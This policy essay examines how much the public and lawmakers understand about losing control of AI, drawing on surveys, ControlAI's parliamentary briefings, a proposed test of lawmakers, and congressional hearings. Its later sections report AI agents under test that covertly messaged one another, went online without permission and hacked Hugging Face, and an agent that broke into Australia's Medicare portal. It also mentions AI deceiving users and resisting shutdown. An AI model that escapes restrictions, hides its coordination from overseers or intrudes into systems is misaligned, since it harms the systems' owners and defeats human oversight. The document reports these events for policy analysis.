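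Experts' views may be harder to change than the public's. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each to read one of four texts: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on how AI could escape control, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies in general, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a baseline, a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but Field could not show that the readings had any effect.

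Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews and may be defensive about them, but his survey was too small to support this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. In the larger experiments, headlines shifted the public's views by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. A survey of this size would probably have missed a shift that small among experts.

### Messages that campaigners test

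Campaigners have tested which messages about AI work best, and several of them now advise against starting with extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to anything in their own lives. They say concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. The Centre for Future Generations' summary of the work, *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, singles out risks to jobs and to children.

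In March 2026 the British research group Social Change Lab ran a larger test, a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 adults. It measured how willing people were to act on different AI harms, which is more useful to a campaign than measuring worry, because many people worry about things they never act on. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends the trial to people in AI safety, whose communication with outsiders has so far centred on catastrophe.

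This advice has a drawback if the aim is to prevent a loss of control. A father who joins a campaign because chatbots might harm his children will want age limits and better filters. He may stop campaigning once he gets them, and neither would help anyone notice an AI agent copying itself to other servers.

Explaining the danger can also persuade people. Noah Wilson, who wants advocates to spread accessible information about AI risk, ran a pilot study in which participants read a three-minute article on superintelligence. The article used a story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about a child who inherits an enormous company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell an honest applicant from one who only seems honest, much as developers may be unable to tell whether an AI is safe or merely behaves well in tests. Afterward, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned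 about catastrophic risks, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation.

### Persuasion and understanding

Suppose three people at the Harvard event started with an estimate of 50%. The first raises it to 70% because Soares seems clever and sincere. The second also raises it to 70%, but because she now sees that training can produce goals the developers never chose. The third understands this equally well but thinks of a reason it might not lead to disaster, and lowers his estimate to 30%. The survey would record the same change for the first two, although only the second learned anything about AI, and would show the third moving in the wrong direction.

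None of these experiments could tell such people apart. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including feelings about AI, support for regulation and willingness to sign a petition, but none tested whether people knew how AI works. Field measured experts' knowledge by asking how familiar they were with certain terms, not by asking them to explain any. In the Harvard study, confidence in estimates rose most among people with little prior familiarity, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The paper interprets increased confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. That may be right, but a persuasive talk can also make people more confident without improving their understanding.

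A proper test of how information changes people's understanding of AI would be easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read an explanation, a frightening story or something irrelevant, and then ask them questions with right answers, such as whether engineers could always repair a misbehaving model by finding the faulty line of code, or what might still be wrong with a model that passes every safety test. The same people could answer again a month later. If the frightening story raised concern as much as the explanation did but didn't improve people's answers, that would show that campaigners can make people more worried about AI without helping them understand it.

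Deliberation gives people more time to learn than a headline does. In a Deliberative Poll, a method associated with James Fishkin, ordinary people study balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question experts, and answer the same survey before and after. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one held in October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States, another 52 from Colorado, and control groups. It concerned a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers, so it has little bearing on loss of control. The lab also ran a separate forum on AI agents, where participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were more cautious about riskier ones, a sensible view that does not depend on expecting a catastrophe.

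Citizens' assemblies go further and ask people to write recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, in which 40 citizens agreed on 20 proposals. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are very good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, because these questions need reflection more than technical skill. Assemblies work slowly, so they are a poor choice for diagnosing an urgent incident. This seems right, since 40 citizens could decide whether a 1% risk of disaster is acceptable but would need experts to estimate the risk.

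A citizens' assembly teaches only its members unless others learn from its conclusions. In Oregon, small panels of randomly chosen voters have studied ballot measures and written a page about each for the official voters' pamphlet. Researchers found that voters who read these pages knew more about the measures. Nobody has shown that this would work for AI risk, but it is one of the few methods with some evidence of spreading knowledge as well as opinions.

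### Can voters rely on people who know more?

Few voters will study machine learning, and many political scientists think they don't need to. Anthony Downs pointed out in 1957 that a single vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study policy. They use informational shortcuts instead, such as a party label or an endorsement from a group they trust.

Some of the best evidence that voters can use shortcuts in place of detailed knowledge comes from Arthur Lupia's study of five complicated insurance measures on California's 1988 ballot. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like those who had mastered the details. Larry Bartels found less reassuring evidence in presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. He compared poorly informed voters with otherwise similar well-informed ones, and estimated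 that incumbents did about five percentage points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate. There would have been no such gap if shortcuts were a perfect substitute for knowledge.

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argue that people can use a speaker's advice as a shortcut if they believe the speaker is knowledgeable and shares their interests. Otherwise, they need another reason to believe the speaker, such as a penalty for lying or the speaker having to give something up to make the claim.

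AI risk does not meet these conditions well. The people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them, and three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in those companies' leaders. The research firm Engagious (2026) saw the effect in a dial test, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. The message told participants to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious rewrote the script for a second round after the full extent of the Hugging Face attack became known.

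The shortcut that helped Californians could mislead people about AI. A voter who distrusts the insurance industry can oppose whatever it supports. If she treats AI companies the same way, she will oppose safety rules because Amodei and Altman want them. She might be right to oppose them if the rules mainly hurt smaller rivals. But to find out, she would have to study the rules, which is the work the shortcut is meant to avoid.

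Actions that require a company to give something up should be more convincing than its warnings. OpenAI's pauses in training give people a better reason to believe in the danger than an executive's essay does. Independent experts would be a better source still, but they disagree widely about the danger, and the public may not think of them. When Li and colleagues asked who should deal with the harms of generative AI, 49% of participants mentioned governments and 47% mentioned AI companies, but few mentioned researchers or auditors.

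Voters can also judge a government by results and vote it out when things go badly, even if they don't know why things went badly. This works reasonably well for recessions. It would be useless after an irreversible loss of control, and before one, voters may be unable to tell whether a government has been careful or just lucky.

However, voters may not need to understand the danger to support action against it. In its first round of tests, Engagious found that people supported six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This weakens the claim that governments will act only when the public grasps the danger, because some rules may already have enough support. But voters can't easily tell a strong rule from a weak one. If a legislature required chatbots to give accurate answers, someone who thinks AI is a database might believe the problem had been solved.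 Whether the rules would help prevent loss of control would depend mainly on what legislators and their advisers know.

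## What surveys and briefings show about lawmakers' understanding

Nobody seems to have tested a representative sample of any national legislature on how AI works or how people could lose control of it. Surveys of officials cover how well informed they feel, whether they use AI and which laws they would support. People who brief lawmakers give more detailed accounts, but most of these briefers also want lawmakers to act.

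### How well informed officials feel

The most careful survey covers local government and is now mainly of historical interest. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of random samples of American local officials, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The second wave came within six months of ChatGPT's release. Just over half said they were not adequately informed to make decisions about AI. Officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also benefits for innovation and infrastructure.

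Most of the local officials surveyed supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported it more consistently, but Republican support grew to a majority between the survey's two waves. That is a large change in a short time, and the survey can't show whether these officials had learned anything about AI or had only heard more about it. Random sampling keeps researchers from choosing officials who already care about the subject, but officials who don't care can still ignore the invitation. Local officials also have little say over frontier AI and are more likely to decide whether the police may buy facial recognition software.

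The best available evidence on members of a national parliament is Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). In May 2023, the polling firm YouGov questioned a representative sample of 108 British MPs. Only 23% felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society, while 44% felt optimistic about AI, so at least 21% were optimistic without feeling they understood its implications. The technology news site Verdict reports that 69% of the MPs lacked confidence in the country's regulators to deal with AI.

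In a sample this small, 23% is about 25 people, and the true figure could easily be seven points higher or lower. The survey was also taken before the July 2024 election, which brought more than 300 new MPs into the Commons.

MPs' own assessments are also a poor measure of how well they understand AI. An MP who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database may feel she understands AI well, while a colleague who knows how little developers can explain about their own models may say he doesn't. A proper test could find that more or fewer than 23% of MPs understood AI, and they might not be the same MPs who said they did.

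### Surveys since 2025

Recent surveys of officials are mostly about using AI or regulating it. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff and found that AI informs the views of 27% of them, up from 17% a year earlier and about level with experts and web searches. Among the general public, regular chatbot users were no better than other people at saying how a chatbot produces its answers, so the increase probably hasn't taught policymakers much about how AI works. Some of them may also be learning about AI risk from products whose makers they are supposed to oversee.

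State legislators seem to be in a similar position. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes a poll that 40 of Ohio's 132 state legislators answered. Most used AI in their work and believed it made them more efficient, but the poll also found confusion about how to regulate AI and who should do so. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* uses a larger survey of 129 state legislators from 44 states. That survey was designed to study how AI becomes a partisan issue, which matters for whether laws pass, but it doesn't measure what legislators know.

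Two surveys of congressional staff do not show how well aides understand AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of aides preferred a reasonable combination of federal and state rules to a single set of federal rules. An aide can hold that opinion without knowing anything about AI. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that only 11% of respondents thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress, compared with 43% for protections for children online. They may have been right, but party politics or a crowded calendar could block a framework as easily as ignorance could.

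Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its MPs and staff to plan their training, the Inter-Parliamentary Union reports. It found that their knowledge of AI was uneven and that they had significant gaps in awareness of how to govern it. Surveying everyone avoids the problem of choosing a sample, and few richer parliaments seem to have tried it. But a survey of training needs covers much more than loss of control, and most legislators in any country need to learn how to use AI safely at work before they study how it might escape human control.

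People who work on national security are much more worried. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) is based on a survey of 111 American practitioners and policymakers. Most expected that within a few years there would be systems resembling artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and that superintelligence would follow soon after. A researcher at the institute says that a sizeable minority feared AI would escape human control.

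These respondents were unusually familiar with the subject. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 17%, or about 19 people, had served in Congress as members, staff or employees of a support agency. Their answers don't show what a typical official thinks, but their opinion of their colleagues is still of interest. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* quotes complaints about a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" and about dependence on companies for expertise. Specialists in any field tend to think their bosses know too little about it, but unlike pollsters, they have watched those bosses make decisions.

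### What surprised British parliamentarians

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has probably talked to more British parliamentarians about losing control of AI than anyone else. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave between September 2024 and February 2026, usually with a colleague. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were for staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

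Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to. This is the most important observation in her account, because a lawmaker who thinks somebody wrote the deception into the program may draw other mistaken conclusions, such as that an honest company has nothing to worry about.

García Martínez's earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), estimates that roughly 80–85% of the parliamentarians she had met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most of these had done little more than occasionally use a chatbot for basic tasks such as help with a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Others assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people.

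One parliamentarian told her that if a company were developing a system with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it, because "That is what boards are for!" This mistake is more reasonable than the others, since boards can stop projects. But they can do so only if they know something is wrong, and even a well-informed board may hesitate if it expects a rival to continue.

These accounts are more convincing than an opinion poll in one respect, because someone who spends 45 minutes with a lawmaker can ask why he believes what he does. The confusion about who programs an AI's behaviour also fits what surveys of the public have found. If 45% of Americans think a chatbot looks up its answers, more than a few British politicians probably do too.

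However, García Martínez's percentage is an impression rather than a measurement, and her job is to persuade parliamentarians to act. Her group gives short briefings, so it would hope to find that lawmakers know little and that a short briefing can fix this. The parliamentarians who agreed to meet her may also differ from those who didn't. She began by looking for people interested in AI, which suggests that the rest of Parliament knew even less. But an MP who already understood machine learning might have seen no reason to accept an introductory briefing. The first effect is probably larger, since there are few such MPs, but nobody has checked.

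Politicians' lack of time explains much of their lack of knowledge. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some members of the Lords have none. Offices this small can't spare anyone to read a long technical report. Several MPs and their staff also told García Martínez that technology companies often lobby them about AI's benefits. She found that a lawmaker's background mattered more than party. A background in computer science helped, for instance, as did experience with environmental problems that require international cooperation.

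Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask what he or she could do about the problem, and added, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Some others saw little hope of controlling something as powerful as advanced AI because, they pointed out, governments hadn't even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. These people understood the danger but doubted that they, or anyone in government, could respond to it.

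### What a signature shows

ControlAI asks the people it briefs to support a short statement. The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It also says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that the UK should deliver on its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. When García Martínez first showed it to staff and MPs, they told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it.

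The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because each risked looking foolish alone. Support then grew steadily with the number of briefings until there were 40 or 50 supporters. After that it grew faster, as constituents wrote to their MPs and supporters introduced colleagues. García Martínez reports that in December 2025 MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a prohibition on superintelligence. In January 2026 members raised the subject in two House of Lords debates, one specifically about an international moratorium, and repeatedly questioned ministers about the government's plans.

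García Martínez describes a public stance as a verifiable signal that parliamentarians understand the issue and care about it. The claim that they care is reasonable, because a politician who signs a statement about extinction risks some ridicule, and few would do it if they thought the idea was nonsense.

But a signature is poor evidence of understanding. The sentence about extinction is only a report of what other people have said, so it is true even if they are wrong. A lawmaker could sign because she wants stricter rules for AI companies in general, or because the government promised such rules and hasn't delivered them. She could do so without knowing why an AI might resist being shut down.

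ControlAI's way of presenting the issue makes signatures even harder to interpret. García Martínez recommends starting with the names of the scientists and executives who signed a similar warning in 2023, and letting the lawmaker read down the list. This is sensible advice for an advocate without much authority of her own, but it means some lawmakers will have been convinced by the names rather than the argument. Later supporters may also have joined because colleagues they trusted had already done so. That would have helped the campaign grow quickly, but these supporters would have needed to understand less than the first ten did, so their signatures would be weaker evidence of knowledge.

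Speeches are better evidence of understanding, because a lawmaker who speaks about superintelligence may have to answer an unexpected question about it. Drafting a law is better evidence still. On 18 March 2026, MPs from several parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. Whoever wrote it knew that somebody must have the power to halt a dangerous system. But Alex Sobel, the MP who drafted it, had input from the campaign group ControlAI, so we can't tell how much of that knowledge was his own.

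### An assessment of the campaign

The most detailed evaluation of ControlAI's work in Parliament was co-written by lgonza, a member of a group called Torchbearer Community. The evaluation is not independent, because Torchbearer collaborates with ControlAI, some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The authors disclose all this and provide enough figures for readers to check their main claims.

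By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had about three full-time staff working on this and had started with no contacts in Parliament. Of the politicians who met its staff before taking a position, 48.5% went on to sign, up from about one in three in García Martínez's 2025 post. If that rate applied to all 160 or so meetings, about 78 signatures came after a briefing. The other 47, more than a third of the total, would then have come from people who signed by email or before their meeting began, so ControlAI can't have taught them much in person.

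The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and calls it among the fastest and most resource-efficient. The second part of this looks right, but how fast it was depends on what one counts:

| Campaign | Support it won | Time | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 8 |
| ControlAI, MPs only | About 46 MPs | 16 months | 3 |
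| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 7 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 4 |

Counting only MPs, the People's Pledge gained supporters more than twice as fast as ControlAI. It had great advantages, including a sympathetic press and a public that already wanted a referendum. MPs could support the Big Ask by signing a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little. The 16 months are counted from December 2024, but García Martínez dates her first briefings to that September. Counting from September lowers ControlAI's average from eight a month to about six, which is still impressive for three people with an unfamiliar cause.

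The assessment measures the campaign's success by signatures, debates and a proposed amendment. These are reasonable goals for a campaign, but they don't show what lawmakers learned. ControlAI would have done equally well by these measures if half its supporters had forgotten the briefing within a week.

The same assessment counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. In the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. The assessment acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because ControlAI focuses on ordinary members of Parliament and companies on ministers. Company staff know more about frontier models than almost anyone else, so ministers may have learned a great deal from them, but they met few other people who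 could tell them what the companies left out.

### Accounts from Washington

García Martínez quotes an advocate, writing under the name Mass_Driver, who was shocked by how little US congressional offices knew. In December 2024 at least five offices, including some whose members sat on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. In February 2025 a member of the House of Representatives didn't know that large language models are not naturally interpretable, meaning that people can't simply read how they reach their answers. Two months later the director of a district office asked for material to help explain what a data centre is.

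Some of these gaps are more serious than others. The director of a district office deals mainly with local people and may have wanted the material for them. Few lawyers outside employment law could say exactly whom the whistleblower statutes protect. But a legislator who thinks experts can read a model's reasoning like a balance sheet will overestimate what an inspection can find, and will probably write a law that relies too heavily on inspections.

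*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes frequent meetings with policymakers who were convinced that AI companies had their systems under control. It also describes a June 2025 conversation in which an adviser on AI policy said that Congress, with some important exceptions, didn't seem to believe the companies when they said they were building superintelligence. Legislators who knew about these announcements may have misjudged the companies' intent by taking them for marketing, as some AI researchers would have.

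All these stories come from people who think Congress should be far more alarmed, and they naturally remember the most startling conversations. An advocate who finds forty of fifty offices well informed will tell stories about the other ten. The stories also all predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked outside systems and many officials began to speak publicly about the danger.

Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* suggests that Congress still knows too little about AI. In June 2026, two members of the House released a draft framework for governing frontier models that runs to almost 270 pages. State legislators introduced 1,346 bills on AI that year. Congress relies heavily on briefings from industry and on fellows, outside experts who join an office temporarily and are often paid by someone other than Congress. Until 1995, it funded its own Office of Technology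 Assessment, which gave members impartial technical advice.

### What officials discussed at the Capitol

On 18 September 2025 about 80 people met in the US Capitol to discuss advanced AI and national security. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion. Two Democratic House members took part: Bill Foster, who has a doctorate in physics, and Ted Lieu, who has a degree in computer science. The others included government officials, academics, think-tank experts and people from industry.

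The forum discussed how policymakers should define advanced AI, which warning signs would show that it was becoming more autonomous, and what the government could usefully do without knowing when that would happen. Participants wanted definitions based on what a system can do, such as automating research or working alone for long periods. They thought officials could learn little about the danger from a model's score on a law school admission test. Several speakers also wanted agencies to write plans for a loss of control and rehearse them before a crisis.

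Their account of the danger was accurate and fairly sophisticated. They expected a failure to look more like a lasting pattern of behaviour than a single error, and to be hard to detect, interrupt or reverse. Systems rewarded for reaching goals might deceive people or avoid being shut down if that helped them continue. Hidden or poorly monitored computing facilities would make this harder to notice.

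We can't tell whether any elected official said these things, because the meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded the event and helped organise it, and a politician who comes to such a meeting is already interested. The meeting shows that some people close to American policy understood loss of control well in 2025, but it is not evidence about the typical member of Congress, who did not attend.

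Participants also stressed that AI systems at the time mostly worked as tools that depended on human direction. That was a fair description in September 2025, but ten months later a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Even an official who had learned everything taught at the forum would have needed to update an important part of it within a year.

When lawmakers choose the subject themselves, they raise a wider range of worries. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* reproduces a news report about a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held with AI executives and academics. One concern was that a model's own idea of moral behaviour might keep the armed forces from taking lethal action. Representative Yassamin Ansari asked about the use of AI in the war with Iran, its energy use and its effects on the climate. The concern about lethal action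 assumes that an AI may act on something other than its user's wishes, so whoever raised it had understood misalignment, though as a problem of military obedience.

### A fair test

A better way to find out what lawmakers know would be to ask them questions with right answers, perhaps one for each of the four practical points an official needs to understand.

| Question | Correct answer | Tempting mistake |
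|---|---|---|
| A model has started to hide its errors from users. Can its developer always find and delete the instruction that causes this? | No. Training can produce such behaviour without any instruction. | Yes, because a programmer must have put it there. |
| A model passes every safety test before release. What could still be wrong with it? | It may behave differently in situations the tests didn't cover, or when it recognises a test. | Nothing serious, or the company would have found it. |
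| A company has published a model's weights and a minister orders their withdrawal. What happens to the copies people have already downloaded? | They still work. | The company can switch them off. |
| How has the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own changed over the past two years? | It has grown many times over. | It has grown slightly. |

Each question should have a "don't know" option, so that an honest answer doesn't look like a mistake. The third would need a country-specific companion question about who can legally order a developer to shut down a model on its own servers. Lawyers would have to determine the correct answer in advance, and in some countries they might find that nobody has that power.

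A test of lawmakers' understanding must not favour one side of the argument about AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing booklet for policymakers, describes three common views: that AI is mostly hype, that it is a powerful but normal technology, and that it may lead to superintelligence. Someone who holds any of these views should be able to get full marks. Researchers could ensure this by having prominent sceptics and pessimists agree on the answers before anyone takes the test. They could ask separately how worried each lawmaker is and see whether the more worried lawmakers score higher.

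Another danger is that lawmakers can repeat a slogan without understanding it. ControlAI teaches them that AI is "grown, not built", which is a good summary but easy to memorise. A lawmaker who has memorised it might answer the first question correctly without knowing why the answer is right. An interviewer could follow up by describing a bill that requires developers to remove all deceptive instructions from their code, and asking what effect it would have. Someone who understands the slogan will see that the bill could leave most of the problem unsolved.

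A university or a parliament's own research service should run the test, without funding from AI companies or campaign groups. The researchers would invite a random sample of members and the aide who advises each of them on technology, promise not to publish individual scores, and report how many people refused. Refusals would be the main weakness, since politicians have little to gain from a quiz and those who expect to do badly have the most reason to avoid it. In a chamber of 650 members, answers from 200 would give results accurate to within about six percentage points, if those 200 were typical.

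The same test could also show whether briefings work. Half of the members who agree to a briefing, chosen at random, would have it before the test, and the rest would have it afterwards. ControlAI gives enough briefings to try this. If the first group scored higher, that would be stronger evidence that briefings work than another hundred signatures.

Average scores could still mislead. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel argued that legislatures have committees partly so that a few members can become experts and inform the rest. A parliament where most members fail might be well prepared if the people who write its AI laws pass easily and their colleagues listen to them. The opposite is also possible if the members who understand AI best are not on the committees that oversee it. Researchers should therefore report separate scores for those committees, for party leaders and for their advisers,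 and ask other members whose advice on AI they would follow.

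## How officials responded when AI agents attacked outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The AI agents taking the test were not allowed to use the internet or talk to one another. Without being told to, they found a way to leave each other messages, got online, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

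An earlier attack, on 19 June Canberra time, became public later. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, so it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It read both public and non-public files, but neither the government nor OpenAI has found any sign that it reached patients' records. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches by their own systems.

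OpenAI could still stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, so their attacks were not a full loss of control. But it took days to notice one attack and weeks to notice the other. Officials who had doubted that an AI agent would act against its developer's wishes now had real cases to study.

### Who knew, and when

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got into the servers | 11 July | 19 June |
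| OpenAI knew its agents had done it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| The public found out | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 24 September, from the prime minister |

(The Hugging Face dates are American and the Medicare dates are Australian.)

American officials could read about the Hugging Face attack in the news from 16 July, but OpenAI did not say publicly that its agents were responsible until five days later. OpenAI could have known sooner, because in late May one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and some agents going online without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. METR and Redwood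 Research published their own analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. Officials therefore depend largely on OpenAI's own account of what went wrong in May and June.

The Australian government first heard about the Medicare breach at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, when OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. The agent had got in 83 days earlier, on 19 June Australian time. OpenAI's security team took about 54 days to document the breach, and the company took another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. A law requiring prompt reports could have saved most of those 29 days but none of the first 54,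 because the company hadn't yet noticed the breach.

The government then added to the delay. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found the email the following afternoon and confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news story, reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. If Altman knew about the breach by then, his silence is hard to excuse. But he may not have known, since news of this kind can travel slowly inside a large organisation, as it did inside the Australian government.

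### Congress from July to September

Two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. The bill would let the government order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* that Altman was due to meet Senator Mark Warner within days.

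A resignation set off the broader reaction seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that more lawmakers, including some who rarely say much about AI, responded than after earlier warnings from company staff. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, went on a television talk show and pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, asked for a special session of Congress.

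The day after Coxon's announcement, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Altman. According to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew that agents had gone rogue. He complained that the company had blacked out important details in its report and gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent a separate letter about reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to coordinate with one another.

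Congress returned from its recess on 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei published his first essay on slowing down. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* describes how political leaders responded. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier AI, Chinese access to advanced chips, and AI cyberattacks on American infrastructure. President Trump wrote the same day that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had warned a day earlier against an emergency session.

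On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says the accord is voluntary, relies mainly on internal and external auditors to assess safety, and leaves room for later regulation. Signing it was a real change for Trump, who had dismissed guardrails 15 days earlier. He called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can punish a company for breaking it.

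### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents the next day. He had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The witnesses, none of whom worked for an AI developer, were Chris Painter of METR; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models; the law professor Paul Ohm; Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity firm Dragos; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project.

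*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) summarises Painter's testimony to senators that agents can now complete tasks that would take human experts days, and that they do so much so quickly that people often cannot supervise them in detail. Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Painter wanted companies and the government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and what has gone wrong. Hobbhahn wanted the law to require outside evaluations while a model is still in development or internal use. He also wanted companies to preserve agents' "chain of thought", the written reasoning a model produces as it works, so that investigators can trace what an agent did and why.

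Ohm pointed out that some criminal laws, including laws against hacking, require proof that somebody intended the crime, which may be impossible when an AI agent breaks in without anyone's instructions. He thought consumer protection law and ordinary lawsuits could fill part of the gap, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless.

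Most of the Republicans on the subcommittee talked about competition with China, but Ashley Moody of Florida asked about transparency, incident reporting, fraud and harm to children. The Democrats wanted mandatory standards. Andy Kim of New Jersey said voluntary commitments could turn out to be "empty declarations", and Blumenthal pointed out that a company could stop being morally bound. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

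It was still useful, because senators of both parties heard an accurate account of why people struggle to supervise AI agents, and several of them took up Painter's call for more reporting. It is unclear how much they will remember when they have to vote on a 200-page bill.

### Australia, Britain and the United Nations

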